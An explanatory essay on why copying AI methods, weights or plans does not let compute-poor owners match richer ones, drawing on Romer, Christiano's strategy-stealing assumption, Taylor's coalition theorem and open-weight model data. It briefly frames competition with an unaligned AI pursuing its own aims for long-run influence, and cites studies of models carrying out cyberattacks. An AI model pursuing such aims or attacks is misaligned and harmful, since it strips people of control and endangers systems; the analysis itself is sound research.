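# Copied AI strategies and the compute needed to run them

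## The argument and the terms it uses

A trained AI model is a file of numbers, called its *weights*, and anyone who has the file can copy it at almost no cost. The same is true of a training method or a business plan once somebody has written it down. Running a copy, however, takes chips, electricity and room in a data center, and a chip that one owner is using is unavailable to others. This difference is the basis for the argument that an owner of advanced AI who is short of machines gains little by imitating a rival who has plenty of them. The argument bears on a debate over whether people who use AI partly for human benefit could compete successfully with people who use it only to grow.

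Suppose two owners have the same model file and the same plan, which is to sell software repairs to businesses, but the first has 100,000 chips and the second has 1,000. In this invented example, running one copy of the model takes ten chips, and each copy finishes one repair an hour. The first owner can run 10,000 copies and finish 10,000 repairs an hour, while the second can run 100 copies and finish 100. An order for 50,000 repairs would take the first owner five hours and the second about three weeks. The second owner could not speed up the work by looking at the first owner's files again, because it already has everything in them.

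### Rival and excludable goods

The vocabulary for this comes from economics. Paul Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, wanted to explain economic growth by the deliberate work of people who develop new technology for profit, and he took two terms from the study of public finance to describe what such people produce. A good is *rival* if one person's or firm's use of it precludes use by another. It is *non-rival* if one user in no way limits the next. A good is *excludable* if its owner can prevent others from using it. The two properties are independent, so there are four combinations:

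| | Owner can keep others out | Owner cannot practicably keep others out |
|---|---|---|
| **Rival** | An hour of a chip's time; a factory | A parking space at a shopping center |
| **Non-rival** | A secret algorithm; encrypted code; weights that a developer keeps private | A published paper; weights that a developer has put online |

Romer treats rivalry as a purely technological attribute, whereas excludability depends on both the technology and the legal system. His example of a non-rival good that can be excludable is computer code, which an owner can withhold by encrypting it or by relying on a law against copying. His example of the reverse is a parking space, which fits only one car, but keeping the wrong cars out costs more than the space is worth.

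A secret algorithm is like the encrypted program. Secrecy keeps competitors from using it, but once it leaks, its inventor and a competitor can both make full use of it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) rates data, algorithms and trained models as only moderately excludable. It cites the US government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict access to RSA, an encryption method.

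Romer grants that non-rivalry is an idealization, since every design is stored on some piece of paper or disk. His main point is that copying a design costs a trivial amount compared with creating it. By contrast, he treats a human skill such as the ability to add as rival, because training a second person to add costs as much as training the first, and a person who can add cannot be in two places or work through many problems at once.

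Trained models fall partly on each side of that contrast. The weights are like Romer's design, because an owner pays for the training once and can then copy them as often as it likes. A running copy is more like the person who can add, because it occupies particular chips for as long as it runs. Much of the dispute over imitation depends on whether a writer who calls AI "easy to copy" means the weights or a running copy.

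### What compute is

*Compute* means the chips, electricity and data-center capacity that people use to train and run AI systems. Sastry and colleagues wrote in 2024 that training or deploying an advanced model typically involves tens of thousands of advanced chips, housed in large data centers with fast networking, cooling and an energy supply. An outsider can measure most of this. The chips can be counted, and each has a known speed (in operations per second), memory capacity and rate of exchanging data with other chips. It therefore makes sense to say that one owner has a hundred times as much compute as another, though it would hardly make sense to say the same of talent.

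An AI model's owner uses compute in two stages. Training produces the weights, and *inference* is running the trained model to do work. Someone who obtains a copy of the weights can skip training but still needs chips for inference.

An hour of a chip's time is rival because the chip has a finite throughput. While one user is using some of its computing power, nobody else can use that same power. A cloud company can divide a chip among many customers, but their portions add up to one chip. An owner also cannot save up idle hours, because a chip left unused on Monday does not run any faster on Tuesday.

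Compute is also highly excludable. Anyone who wants to use a chip must possess it or rent time on it, and whoever possesses it can, if nothing else, unplug it from the network. Hackers sometimes get in, but Sastry and colleagues point out that the owner can easily expel them after detecting the intrusion. By contrast, the owner of a stolen model file cannot take back what the thief has already copied.

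That copies are free but machines are scarce also concerns people who want communities to own and govern AI jointly, as a commons. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a classification of such schemes, treats openly available weights as necessary but not sufficient for a shared model, because a developer can release the weights while keeping the data, compute and documentation closed. Of all the layers of an AI system, it finds compute the furthest from the promise of a commons, since compute is concentrated in few hands.

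### The two kinds of owner

The *principal*, or owner, of an AI system is the person, firm or state whose instructions the system follows and whose resources it uses. For the sake of the argument, all AI systems obey their principals faithfully. This sets aside misalignment, in which an AI pursues aims of its own, so that only the principals' aims and resources differ.

A *growth maximizer* is an owner who puts everything into increasing its own resources and influence. A *human-centered principal* also spends some resources on human welfare, or refuses some profitable actions for its sake. In the software-repair example, a human-centered owner might lend 200 of its 1,000 chips to a public hospital, or turn down a profitable contract to build a gambling app that preys on addicts. Either choice leaves it with less to invest than a growth maximizer in the same position would have. Most real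 firms and governments fall somewhere between these types. The types describe only an owner's aims, so a human-centered owner could be the one with 100,000 chips.

The question of whether human-centered owners can keep up comes from a worry about what institutions will do when they no longer need people. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a January 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that economies, states and cultures have served human interests reasonably well because they could not thrive without human participation. In its account, AI systems gradually become better substitutes for people in economic work, decision making, art and companionship. As AI systems replace people, institutions lose their practical reason to look after them, and people lose their influence, even if no AI plots against them. For example, a state has less reason to put its citizens first when its revenue no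 longer comes from their work.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a reply to the paper, agrees that ordinary citizens could lose out to a small number of capital owners, executives and officials. But it finds little in the paper to show that, without misalignment, the loss would extend to all humans, including the people who run the leading states and AI companies and would own the machines.

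An owner with an obedient and very capable AI can tell it to do whatever the fastest-growing competitor is doing and to hold the proceeds for human purposes later. The idea goes back to *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), in which Paul Christiano supposed that a group of humans could match the strategies of an unaligned AI of similar size. If imitation works, caring about people need not be much of a handicap. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is less sure. In his talk *Can goodness compete?*, he asks whether good values might lose in the long run to "locust-like" ones, which maximize growth and power for their own sake, even after engineers have learned to make AI systems obey. He considers a failure of imitation a deeper threat than the waste from conflict.

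### The argument in five steps

The argument from scarce compute gives one reason why imitation might fail. Its premises are these:

1. Owners can copy strategies cheaply, whether the strategy is a method, a trained model or a plan.
2. What a strategy yields depends on the compute it runs on.
3. Copying a strategy moves no compute from one owner to another.
4. Owners start with unequal compute, and the poorer owner cannot readily make up the difference.
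5. So imitation does not let the poorer owner match the richer one.

Premise (1) is a concession to the imitator. If copying were expensive, or if the richer owner could keep its methods secret, the poorer owner would be even further behind, and the conclusion would stand. "Cheaply" also covers two conditions that can fail separately. Duplicating the strategy must cost little, which follows from its being non-rival, and the imitator must have access to it, which depends on how excludable it is.

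Romer has an example that makes premise (2) more exact. A firm spends 10,000 hours of engineering time on the design of a 20-megabyte disk drive. With a $10 million factory and 100 workers it then makes 100,000 drives a year. To make 200,000 it needs a second factory and another 100 workers, but it does not need a second design. If A stands for the non-rival inputs, X for the rival ones, and F(A, X) for the output they give together, then for any multiple λ

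F(A, λX) = λF(A, X).

In the software-repair example, A is the model file and the plan, X is the compute, and λ is 100. Copying makes A the same for both owners but doesn't change X, which is premise (3), so the richer owner's output remains 100 times the poorer owner's. As Romer notes, the equation holds only if X is a complete list of the rival inputs. For an AI company, that list would have to include staff and land as well as chips. Premise (2) is looser than the equation, because it requires only that output depend on compute in some way, which could be weaker or stronger than strict proportion.

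The same example shows why a better design is worth more to a firm with more factories. Romer supposes that if the engineers had spent 20,000 hours, they could have designed a 30-megabyte drive that the same factory and workers could build. Each drive would then hold 10 more megabytes. With the same design, a firm with one factory would gain a million megabytes of storage a year, and a firm with two factories would gain two million.

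Premise (4) combines the fact that owners start with unequal amounts of compute with the claim that the owner with less cannot readily catch up. The initial inequality would matter much less if that owner could soon buy, rent or build the missing compute, or grow faster than the other owner until the gap closed. "Cannot readily" therefore has to rule out all of these, at least over whatever period decides the competition.

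People state the conclusion in a strong and a moderate version. The strong version is that a copied strategy is *worthless* without the compute to run it. Taken literally, this is close to a truism, since a file that never runs does nothing. It becomes a substantive claim if "without the compute" means "with less compute than the strategy requires", because it then implies a minimum amount of compute below which the copy yields nothing useful. The moderate version is that a copied strategy is *worth less* to an owner with less compute, which can be true even if there is no such minimum.

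Another invented example shows how much the two versions differ. Suppose the poorer owner's old method earned $500 a day on its 1,000 chips, and the richer owner's method earns twice as much per chip. On the moderate version, copying doubles the poorer owner's income to $1,000 a day, while the richer owner earns $100,000 a day with the same method. If the method instead works only on 10,000 chips or more, the strong version applies, and the poorer owner still earns $500 a day after copying it.

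Different evidence would also count against each version. If one small firm made good money running a copied model on a modest number of chips, that would count against the strong version, at least for that kind of model, but not against the moderate version. Refuting the moderate version would require showing that small and large owners get about the same total return from the same strategy, or that the poorer owner's compute catches up before the difference matters.

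## What the strategy-stealing assumption claims about owners of unequal size

Step (5) of the argument is that a poorer owner cannot match a richer one by imitation. Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption, which people who expect imitation to work usually appeal to, is about groups of about the same size. Christiano supposes that for any strategy an unaligned AI might use to shape the long-run future, "there is an analogous strategy that a similarly-sized group of ..." to gain "a similar amount of flexible influence over the future". Influence is *flexible* if its holder can decide later what to do with it, as with money in the bank or a chip that can run any model.

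Christiano was thinking of a contest between humans with obedient AI systems and an AI with aims of its own. If all AI systems are obedient, the growth maximizer takes the place of the unaligned AI and the human-centered owners take the place of the humans. "Size" then means the resources each side controls. In the software-repair example, the owner with 1,000 chips is similar in size to a growth maximizer with 1,000 chips, so the assumption covers a contest between those two but not a contest with the owner of 100,000 chips.

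Suppose that humans control 99 percent of the world's resources and an unaligned AI controls 1 percent. If the humans divide into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI, then under the assumption each group gains influence as effectively as the AI does. By symmetry, each of the 100 parties should end up with 1 percent of the influence, so the humans together should end up with 99 percent.

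Christiano thinks this is most plausible for plans to gather resources. An aligned AI can follow such a plan exactly, "except the money goes into the aligned AI's bank account instead". If a plan returns 50 percent on an investment of any size, an owner who invests $1 million ends up with $1.5 million, and an owner who invests $100 million ends up with $150 million. Each holds the same fraction of their combined money as before.

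Other plans give influence to like-minded people, for example by favoring them as collaborators. Christiano thinks an imitator can copy these plans too, but only if its values are about as common as those of the person it copies. A majority can therefore copy a minority's strategy, but the reverse is not always possible. For example, an owner with unusual values who trades only with like-minded owners will have few partners.

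### The argument from Hex

The name "strategy-stealing" comes from the mathematics of board games. In Hex, two players take turns coloring the cells of a board made of hexagons. Red tries to connect the top and bottom with an unbroken red path, and Blue tries to connect the left and right sides with a blue one. Once every cell has a color, exactly one of them has succeeded, so there are no draws. John Nash proved in 1952 that on a symmetric board the player who moves first can always win. Bodwin and Grossman (2019), in *Strategy-Stealing is Non-Constructive*, sketch his proof, which runs as follows:

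1. Suppose the second player had a strategy that always won.
2. The first player could color any cell at all, then pretend to be the second player and follow that strategy.
3. The extra cell can only help, so the first player would win too.
4. Both players cannot win, so the second player has no such strategy. Since there are no draws, the first player must have one.

The first player in this proof uses a strategy that the second player would have had, without watching an opponent and copying the moves. Christiano means something similar. The computer engineer Wei Dai objected that a rival's plan might be too well hidden or too complicated to copy. Christiano replied that the aligned AI would find the plan by whatever procedure the rival used, so it need not observe the plan. Dai suggested that "strategy matching" would be a better name.

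Running the procedure in this reply takes compute. Nash's proof establishes that a winning strategy exists but doesn't show what it is. According to *A handicap strategy for Hex* (Henderson and Hayward, 2015), computer search can find every winning first move on boards of up to 8 by 8 cells, but mathematicians had looked for roughly 60 years without finding an efficient method that works on every board size. Bodwin and Grossman studied a wider class of games, including Hex, to which Nash's argument applies. They proved that finding a best first move in these games is *PSPACE-hard*, which means at least as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for such problems. The result is about the class as a whole, and some games in it are easy. In one, the players claim the lines between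 points, and all first moves are equally good.

Owners who don't obtain a finished plan have to repeat the search for one, which takes compute, and they could fall behind a rival with more compute before either side acts on a plan. Christiano's condition about size avoids this problem, since a group with as much compute as its rival can run the same search.

Nash's proof also requires a symmetric board. On a board of 4 by 5 cells, one player's two sides are closer together than the other's, and Henderson and Hayward describe how the player with the closer sides can win even when moving second. The method, which they credit to Claude Shannon, divides the cells into pairs. Whenever the opponent colors one cell of a pair, the player colors the other. Knowing the method doesn't help the opponent, because it works only for the player with the shorter distance to cover. A poorer owner who has copied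 a richer one's files is in a similar position to the opponent.

Extra resources can even make up for not knowing the best strategy. Nash's proof shows that the first player can win Hex on an 11 by 11 board, but it doesn't give the moves. If the first player may color two cells on the opening turn instead of one, Henderson and Hayward give a complete winning strategy that a computer can follow quickly.

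Hex is a poor model of competition between AI owners in other ways too. In Hex, two players take turns and the winner takes everything, whereas there are many AI owners, who act at the same time and each end up with part of the total. Christiano's argument about the 99 groups relies on a theorem about a different kind of game.

### Taylor's theorem

The theorem comes from *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*, by the AI alignment researcher Jessica Taylor. In a *unit-sum game*, each of n players chooses an action and receives a share of a prize, where the shares are never negative and always add up to 1. The shares may depend on all the players' actions and on a fact about the world, X, that the players do not know. The game is *symmetric* if the players' identities make no difference, so two players who swapped actions would also swap shares. A *coalition* is a set of players who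 choose their actions together according to a policy, which may involve chance.

To apply this to compute, one can treat every chip as a player. If the world had 100 chips, an owner of 95 would be a coalition of 95 players. Symmetry means that a chip used in a given way brings in the same amount whoever owns it.

Let k be a whole number greater than 1. Taylor proves that if a coalition contains at least (k − 1)/k of the players, then, given the policies of all the other coalitions, it has a policy that brings it an expected share of at least (k − 1)/k, whatever X is. Setting k = 100 gives Christiano's 99 percent.

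The proof generalizes the argument about the 99 groups. It treats everyone outside the large coalition as a single rival with at most 1/k of the players. The large coalition divides into k − 1 groups of the rival's size, and any players left over do as they like. Each group independently chooses its actions using the rival's policy. By symmetry, the rival and each of these groups have the same expected share. These k equal shares cannot add up to more than 1, so the rival's share is at most 1/k and the large coalition gets the rest.

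Because the groups act independently, the majority needs no more coordination than the minority does. Taylor raises this point because a small coalition may find it easier to spy on a large one than the large one does to spy on it, so a plan that required the whole majority to keep a secret would be fragile.

Minorities have no such guarantee, which Taylor proves with a guessing game. Each player names a number, and the players who named the majority's number divide the prize equally. Suppose there are 100 players and 100 numbers to choose from, and a coalition of 60 secretly picks one number at random. The other 40 can only guess, and on average they get less than 1 percent of the prize between them. Knowing the majority's policy doesn't help them, because the policy is to pick at random, and copying it only gives them another random number.

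Even a majority can get less than its proportional share. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in a comment on Taylor's post that her guarantee cannot be improved. In a game that illustrates this, five players each choose red or blue. Everyone in the larger group pays a dollar, and the smaller group divides the money. If two players agree to choose different colors, the best the other three can do is split two and one, which costs them 50 cents in total. Adding a dollar to each player's result and dividing by five turns this into a unit-sum game. The three players make up 60 percent of the total but get only half the prize, which is exactly what the theorem guarantees for k = 2. The theorem guarantees a coalition a share equal to its size only when that size is a fraction such as 1/2, 2/3 or 99/100.

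A more practical difficulty is that Taylor's players all choose from the same list of actions, but real plans depend on circumstances such as location, as Taylor notes. If a growth maximizer builds a data center next to a particular dam, an imitator cannot build there and has to find another source of cheap power. Taylor suggests treating an action as a way of turning one's own circumstances into a plan, but says it is not obvious how to work out another agent's way of doing this.

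### Keeping a share and reaching parity

The argument about the 99 groups supports the *share claim*, which is that imitators keep the share of resources they started with. This is easy to confuse with the *parity claim*, which is that imitators can equal a rival who started with more. The argument does not support that claim.

An invented example shows how far apart the claims are. Two owners, one human-centered and one a growth maximizer, have 1,000 chips between them. The usual way of doing business increases an owner's chips by half every year. The growth maximizer then finds a method that doubles them every year, and the human-centered owner either copies the method at once or carries on as before. After ten years, the human-centered owner's share of all chips is as follows:

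| Share at the start | Share if it does not copy | Share if it copies |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 52% | 95% |
| 5% | 0.3% | 5% |

Copying keeps the share constant because both holdings are multiplied by the same number. If the human-centered owner starts with H chips and the maximizer with M, and both multiply their chips by g every year, then after t years the human-centered owner's share is

Hgᵗ / (Hgᵗ + Mgᵗ) = H / (H + M).

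By copying, the small owner ends the decade with 51,200 chips instead of the roughly 2,900 it would have had with the old method. The maximizer ends with 972,800, which is 19 times as many, the same ratio as at the start. So in this example the share claim is true and the parity claim is false.

The example assumes that both owners grow equally fast once they use the same method. That would not hold if the human-centered owner spent more of its income on other things, or if some methods worked only for very large owners. The second problem affects a small owner more than a large one. An owner with 95 percent of the chips can divide them into 19 equal groups and have each do what its small rival does, so Taylor's theorem applies. An owner with 5 percent cannot copy its large rival this way, and it keeps its share only if that rival does no better than 19 separate owners with 5 percent each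 would.

Scarce compute is no objection to the strategy-stealing assumption as Christiano stated it, because the assumption already requires groups of similar size. That condition is necessary because some resources, such as chips, are not copied along with a strategy. If an owner could duplicate chips as easily as model weights, the condition would be unnecessary, since even the smallest owner could make enough copies to match the largest.

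That would be bad for human-centered owners if they started with more. Suppose they hold 95 percent of the chips and have a method that gets twice as much work out of each chip as the maximizer's old one does. The maximizer, with 5 percent of the chips, does about 2.6 percent of all the work. If it steals the better method, its share rises to 5 percent. Once both sides use the same method, the maximizer can get beyond 5 percent only with more chips or a better method that the majority fails to copy. Scarce compute protects the human-centered majority here, but it would protect a growth maximizer with 95 percent of the chips just as well, so much depends on who has most of the compute when the competition begins.

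### Ways for imitation to fail between equals

Even between groups of the same size, imitation might not work. Christiano lists eleven ways it could fail, and Lukas Finnveden, in a comment on the post, sorted nine of them by cause. Some goals may be easier to pursue than others. It is easier to build AI systems and institutions for goals whose achievement people can check, and easier to coordinate around simple goals. Humans also have weaknesses that a rival may lack, since they want to stay alive and to stay in touch with the world without going insane, and some values are easier to argue for than others. A rival might bargain by threatening to destroy things, try to reduce what others have, or leave others to provide things that benefit everyone, such as a lower risk of extinction. Humans also want many things besides influence.

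Several of these nine items affect resources. An owner who pays for everyone's safety has less left to invest than one who lets others pay, and spending money to keep people alive and content also leaves an owner with less to invest. But none of the nine is that the humans start with too few resources. The most familiar item, the difficulty of building AI systems that pursue the goals people give them, no longer applies once all AI systems are obedient.

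Owning most of the scarce compute prevents a small rival from catching up by imitation, but it does not rule out blackmail, which is the most important limit on this protection. In Taylor's games the shares always add up to 1, so no player can destroy any of the prize. In reality, an owner with 5 percent of the chips might be able to wreck a large part of everyone else's, and could demand concessions in return for not doing so. The majority could make the same threat, but if it cares about human lives and the maximizer doesn't, it has more to lose from a fight.

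Christiano thinks the assumption is not strictly true but is a good approximation. He explained in the comments that he meant it as something to assume for the sake of an argument, for instance when defending a design for an aligned AI. Dai thought it was really a goal to work toward, and that this goal made sense only if flexible influence would get people most of what they want and the assumption is not too hard to make true. Otherwise, he wrote, it would make more sense to try something else, such as coordinating the world's governments.

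Dai also thought that successful imitation should not be treated as the default until someone described in detail what a person and an AI would do to achieve it. He argued that an AI that defers to its user will respect the user's mistakes, such as failing to understand a subtle strategy well enough to adopt it. Christiano answered that the user would leave the choice of strategy to the AI. The user would tell it to make money and keep the user in control of the proceeds, rather than telling it to start a car company, and the AI would know as much as its unaligned rivals about which resources are worth having.

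This objection is weaker when both rivals own obedient AI, because a growth maximizer also has to rely on plans it does not fully understand. But a growth maximizer can judge a plan afterward by counting its chips and money, while a human-centered owner also has to find out whether the plan hurt anyone. If the human-centered owner insists on knowing this in advance, it may adopt a good plan months after its rival.

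## Copied methods, copied models and copied plans: the compute each still needs

In the software-repair example, the poorer owner copied a finished model and a plan for using it, and lacked only the chips to run more copies. It might instead have copied its rival's method for training the model, or the business plan alone. The amount of compute a copier still needs depends on which of these it copies.

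### What each kind of copy leaves to pay for

Anyone who copies a training method still has to run the training again on their own chips. Engineers measure the compute used in training in *FLOP*, or floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates that Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model from January 2026, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Its much less certain estimates for two models from the summer of 2025 are 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for xAI's Grok 4.

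To turn these into bills, assume that an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, that it keeps up 40 percent of that speed during training, and that it rents for $2 an hour. The last two figures are round numbers for illustration. An owner who repeats the final training run then needs the following:

| Model | Chip-hours | Rental cost | Time on 1,000 chips | Time on 100,000 chips |
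|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 4 million | $8 million | 5.5 months | 40 hours |
| GPT-5 | 46 million | $92 million | 5.2 years | 19 days |
| Grok 4 | 347 million | $694 million | 40 years | 5 months |

An owner with 1,000 chips could repeat the training of Kimi K2.5, but would do better to wait before attempting GPT-5. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability level falls by a factor of about three each year. If that continued, the owner could wait two years, then use the better methods available to train a model as good as GPT-5 in seven months instead of 5.2 years.

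An owner of 1,000 chips who had GPT-5's weights could skip the training, which would take those chips more than five years. Premise (3), that copying moves no compute from one owner to another, is still true of the chips. But an imitator with the weights benefits from the compute the first owner used to train them, so the premise is less of a problem for the imitator than it sounds.

What remains is the cost of inference, which depends on how much work the copier wants done. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter (one of the numbers in the weights) for each *token*, or fragment of a word, in the training text. Running the model takes about two per parameter for each token it reads or writes. The Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, publishes enough about its GLM-5.3-Flash to compare the two. According to Z.ai's *Interim Results Announcement for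 the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026), the model uses 18 billion parameters for each token and learned from about 30 trillion tokens. When Z.ai tried it out on two public platforms under another name, users put more than 62 trillion tokens through it in six days. So, roughly:

- initial training: 6 × 18 billion × 30 trillion ≈ 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP
- six days of use: 2 × 18 billion × 62 trillion ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

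At that rate, running the model uses as much compute in about nine days as its initial training did. On the assumptions above, a copier would save $4.5 million by not training the model, but would need nearly 11,000 chips, at about $520,000 a day, to serve the same users. With 1,000 chips, it could serve about 9 percent of them. The actual number of chips needed could be higher, because chips tend to work less efficiently when running a model than when training one, or lower, because a provider can reuse earlier work when a customer sends the same text again.

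A plan, such as founding a company or automating a factory, can need compute, money, buildings and equipment at every step. Suppose a plan to automate a factory calls for $5 million of robots and 100 chips to control them. At $2 an hour each, the chips cost about $1.75 million a year, so someone copying the plan would have to find most of the first year's money even with free use of the chips. Plans to build a leading AI company are far more expensive. The companies publish a good deal about these plans, so anyone can copy them, but carrying them out still takes the money. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to an estimate in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

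A chip shortage fully affects someone who copies a method, because they need chips both to train the model and to run it. It only partly affects someone who copies a model's weights, because the model is already trained and they need chips only to run it. Someone who copies a plan needs whatever the plan calls for, so shortages of land or robots may limit them more than a shortage of chips.

### The experiments a copier avoids

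Copying a method does save the work of finding it. Laboratories try many ideas before they settle on one, and Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) finds that most of their compute spending goes to experiments. Elsewhere, Epoch AI puts OpenAI's projected spending on compute for research and development at about $5 billion in 2024 and $9 billion in 2025. Under the assumptions in the table above, the final training of GPT-5 would account for about 1 percent of the 2025 figure, although that figure also covers work on other models.

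Barnett's survey suggests that the ideas themselves need much less compute. He listed 36 innovations in *pretraining*, the first and usually largest stage of training, that Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek used in two openly available models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, or in the earlier models these built on. Where the original paper on an innovation gave enough detail, he added up the FLOP of all its experiments. He also estimated the combined speed of the chips used, because some innovations need many chips for only a short time.

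The Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. One H100 running at 40 percent of its peak speed could do that in just over a day. Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of operations. Most of these were more efficient ways of doing the same mathematics, so checking that the result was the same didn't require training a whole model. ZeRO, a technique for spreading training over many chips, is one of the nine, but its inventors needed hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s to test it.

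Barnett then asked how many of the innovations researchers could still have made under a limit on compute. About half would still have been possible if nobody had been allowed more operations than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model. The same was true of a limit of eight H100s. He concludes that such limits alone are unlikely to slow progress in methods dramatically. Owners who are short of compute might therefore invent good methods as well as copy them.

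The requirements are growing, however. Excluding innovations that took negligible operations, the FLOP per innovation rose by a factor of 2.53 a year and hardware speed by a factor of 2.14, while the computing speed a dollar buys rose by a factor of only about 1.3. If the trends continue, Barnett expects the typical innovation in 2028 to need about 1,000 H100s, which is as many as the poorer owner in the software-repair example has in total.

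Barnett's totals also omit failed attempts and much of the later work that showed whether an idea still helped in larger models, because they count only published experiments. He could not include the many methods that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep secret. These gaps probably explain part of the difference between his figures and OpenAI's billions. A copier who learns which ideas work at full scale avoids the failures and the large tests, which may be worth more to it than avoiding the original experiment.

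Some of the savings disappear when the copier uses different hardware. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes optimizations that are specific to one hardware configuration or model size, so engineers have to keep redoing them. Z.ai had to build its own software to run GLM-5.3-Flash on Chinese chips, which have limited memory, and claims the software tripled performance on the same hardware. A rival using H100s could copy that software and gain little from it.

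In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI asks whether copying methods could make up for having a tenth of a rival's compute. Copying has sometimes been quick. A small group of academics nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several laboratories followed within months, some with several times less training compute. But even a laboratory that understood a new method on the day of its release would still have to train a model with it, which Epoch AI supposes might take three months, and its rivals would make further progress in that time. Laboratories with more compute can also copy from those with less. Z.ai and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, still use much more compute on experiments than on their final training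 runs, so copying has evidently not removed their need to experiment.

### Training on a rival's outputs

A laboratory that cannot get a rival's weights can train its own model on a large amount of text produced by the rival's model, a practice called *distillation*. The copier still has to train a model but gets some of the benefit of the rival's training, so distillation lies between copying a method and copying weights. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot (the developer of Kimi) of distilling its Claude models.

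Distilling a model doesn't take much text. Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion tokens were enough to distill DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 into smaller models, and that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude. The smaller models did well on some tests and badly on others. R1, which uses 37 billion parameters for each token, scored 97.3 percent on MATH, a test of competition problems, and 71.5 percent on GPQA Diamond, a test of hard science questions. A distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 83.9 percent on MATH but only 33.8 percent on GPQA Diamond, where guessing among the four answers would get 25 percent.

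Epoch AI estimates, in what it calls a weak guess, that distillation can cut the compute needed for broadly similar abilities several-fold but probably not tenfold. Distilled models may also perform better on tests than in use. To reason well across many kinds of task, a model usually also has to learn by its own trial and error, which takes more compute. The original developer can prevent distillation by keeping its best model private, but not once others have the weights.

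### The strong version and the models anyone can download

Developers such as Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek put the weights of many of their models online. These *open-weight* models allow a direct test of the strong version of the argument, that a copied strategy yields nothing useful below some minimum amount of compute.

Running a model requires a minimum number of chips, because together they must have enough memory to hold it. GLM-5.3-Flash has 320 billion parameters, though it uses only 18 billion at a time. At one byte per parameter, the file is 320 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so four could just hold the file, and a few more would leave memory for the computation. Eight would rent for $16 an hour at the price assumed above, which is too much for many individuals but well within the means of a small firm.

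Useful work can also be cheap. In July 2026, the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models, published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which measured how well open-weight models carry out cyberattacks in simulated networks. An attempt using 100 million tokens cost about $85 with either of two closed models from Anthropic, compared with an estimated $46 with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro at the developers' advertised prices. An October 2026 study listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* used GLM-5.3 to turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received them. This cost roughly $1,000 for each of six releases.

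The uses also extend beyond tests. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, consider GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding and other tasks from which Anthropic earns most of its money. By contrast, they think almost nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. The strong version of the claim is therefore false for copied weights, at least for ordinary commercial work. It is more plausible for a method for training the largest models, because an owner of 1,000 chips might finish years too late for the result to be worth anything.

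The open-weight models a copier can get for free lag behind the best closed models. In May 2026, Epoch AI compared the two groups on its Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. For each day from January 1 to May 28, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which no closed model had been significantly better. The average lag was four months, or six months if the open-weight model had to score higher than every closed model. The average gap in scores was 8 points, about as much as OpenAI's models gained between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

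AISI found a similar lag in cyber tasks. It gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging in difficulty from what a data analyst might manage to expert level. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On a longer exercise, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI treats the longer exercises as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. In 2025, AISI measured lags of 6 to 10 months.

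These figures may make the open-weight models look better than they are. Epoch AI points out that such models tend to do worse on private tests, and that closed laboratories do not always release their best work. AISI warned that its result did not show whether open-weight models would match the large advances in cyber ability that two closed models made in April 2026. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model for cyber work at its release, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. By October, Epoch AI put GLM-5.3's lag in cyber ability at six to seven months, using its own index, which is not directly comparable with AISI's tests.

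Even so, the lag is only several months, despite a large difference in training compute. Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on the Capabilities Index, and GPT-5, which came out less than six months earlier, scored 150. If Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5 is right, Kimi K2.5's final training run used about a tenth as much compute. A copier therefore needs the full training compute only if it repeats the original run. If it waits a few months, it can train a model of similar capability with less compute, or download the weights of one that someone else has trained.

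### What a lag in capability leaves out

A model gets the same score on a capability test whether its owner can run one copy or a million. The lag therefore measures how good each copy is, not how many copies an owner can run or for how long. If both owners in the software-repair example used the best open-weight model, they would lag behind the leading closed model by the same amount, but one would still finish 100 times as many repairs.

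More efficient software and chips don't remove this difference. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* lists an estimate that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of compute could therefore do about 1.8 times as much of this work. Both owners benefit from such a gain, so the ratio between them stays the same.

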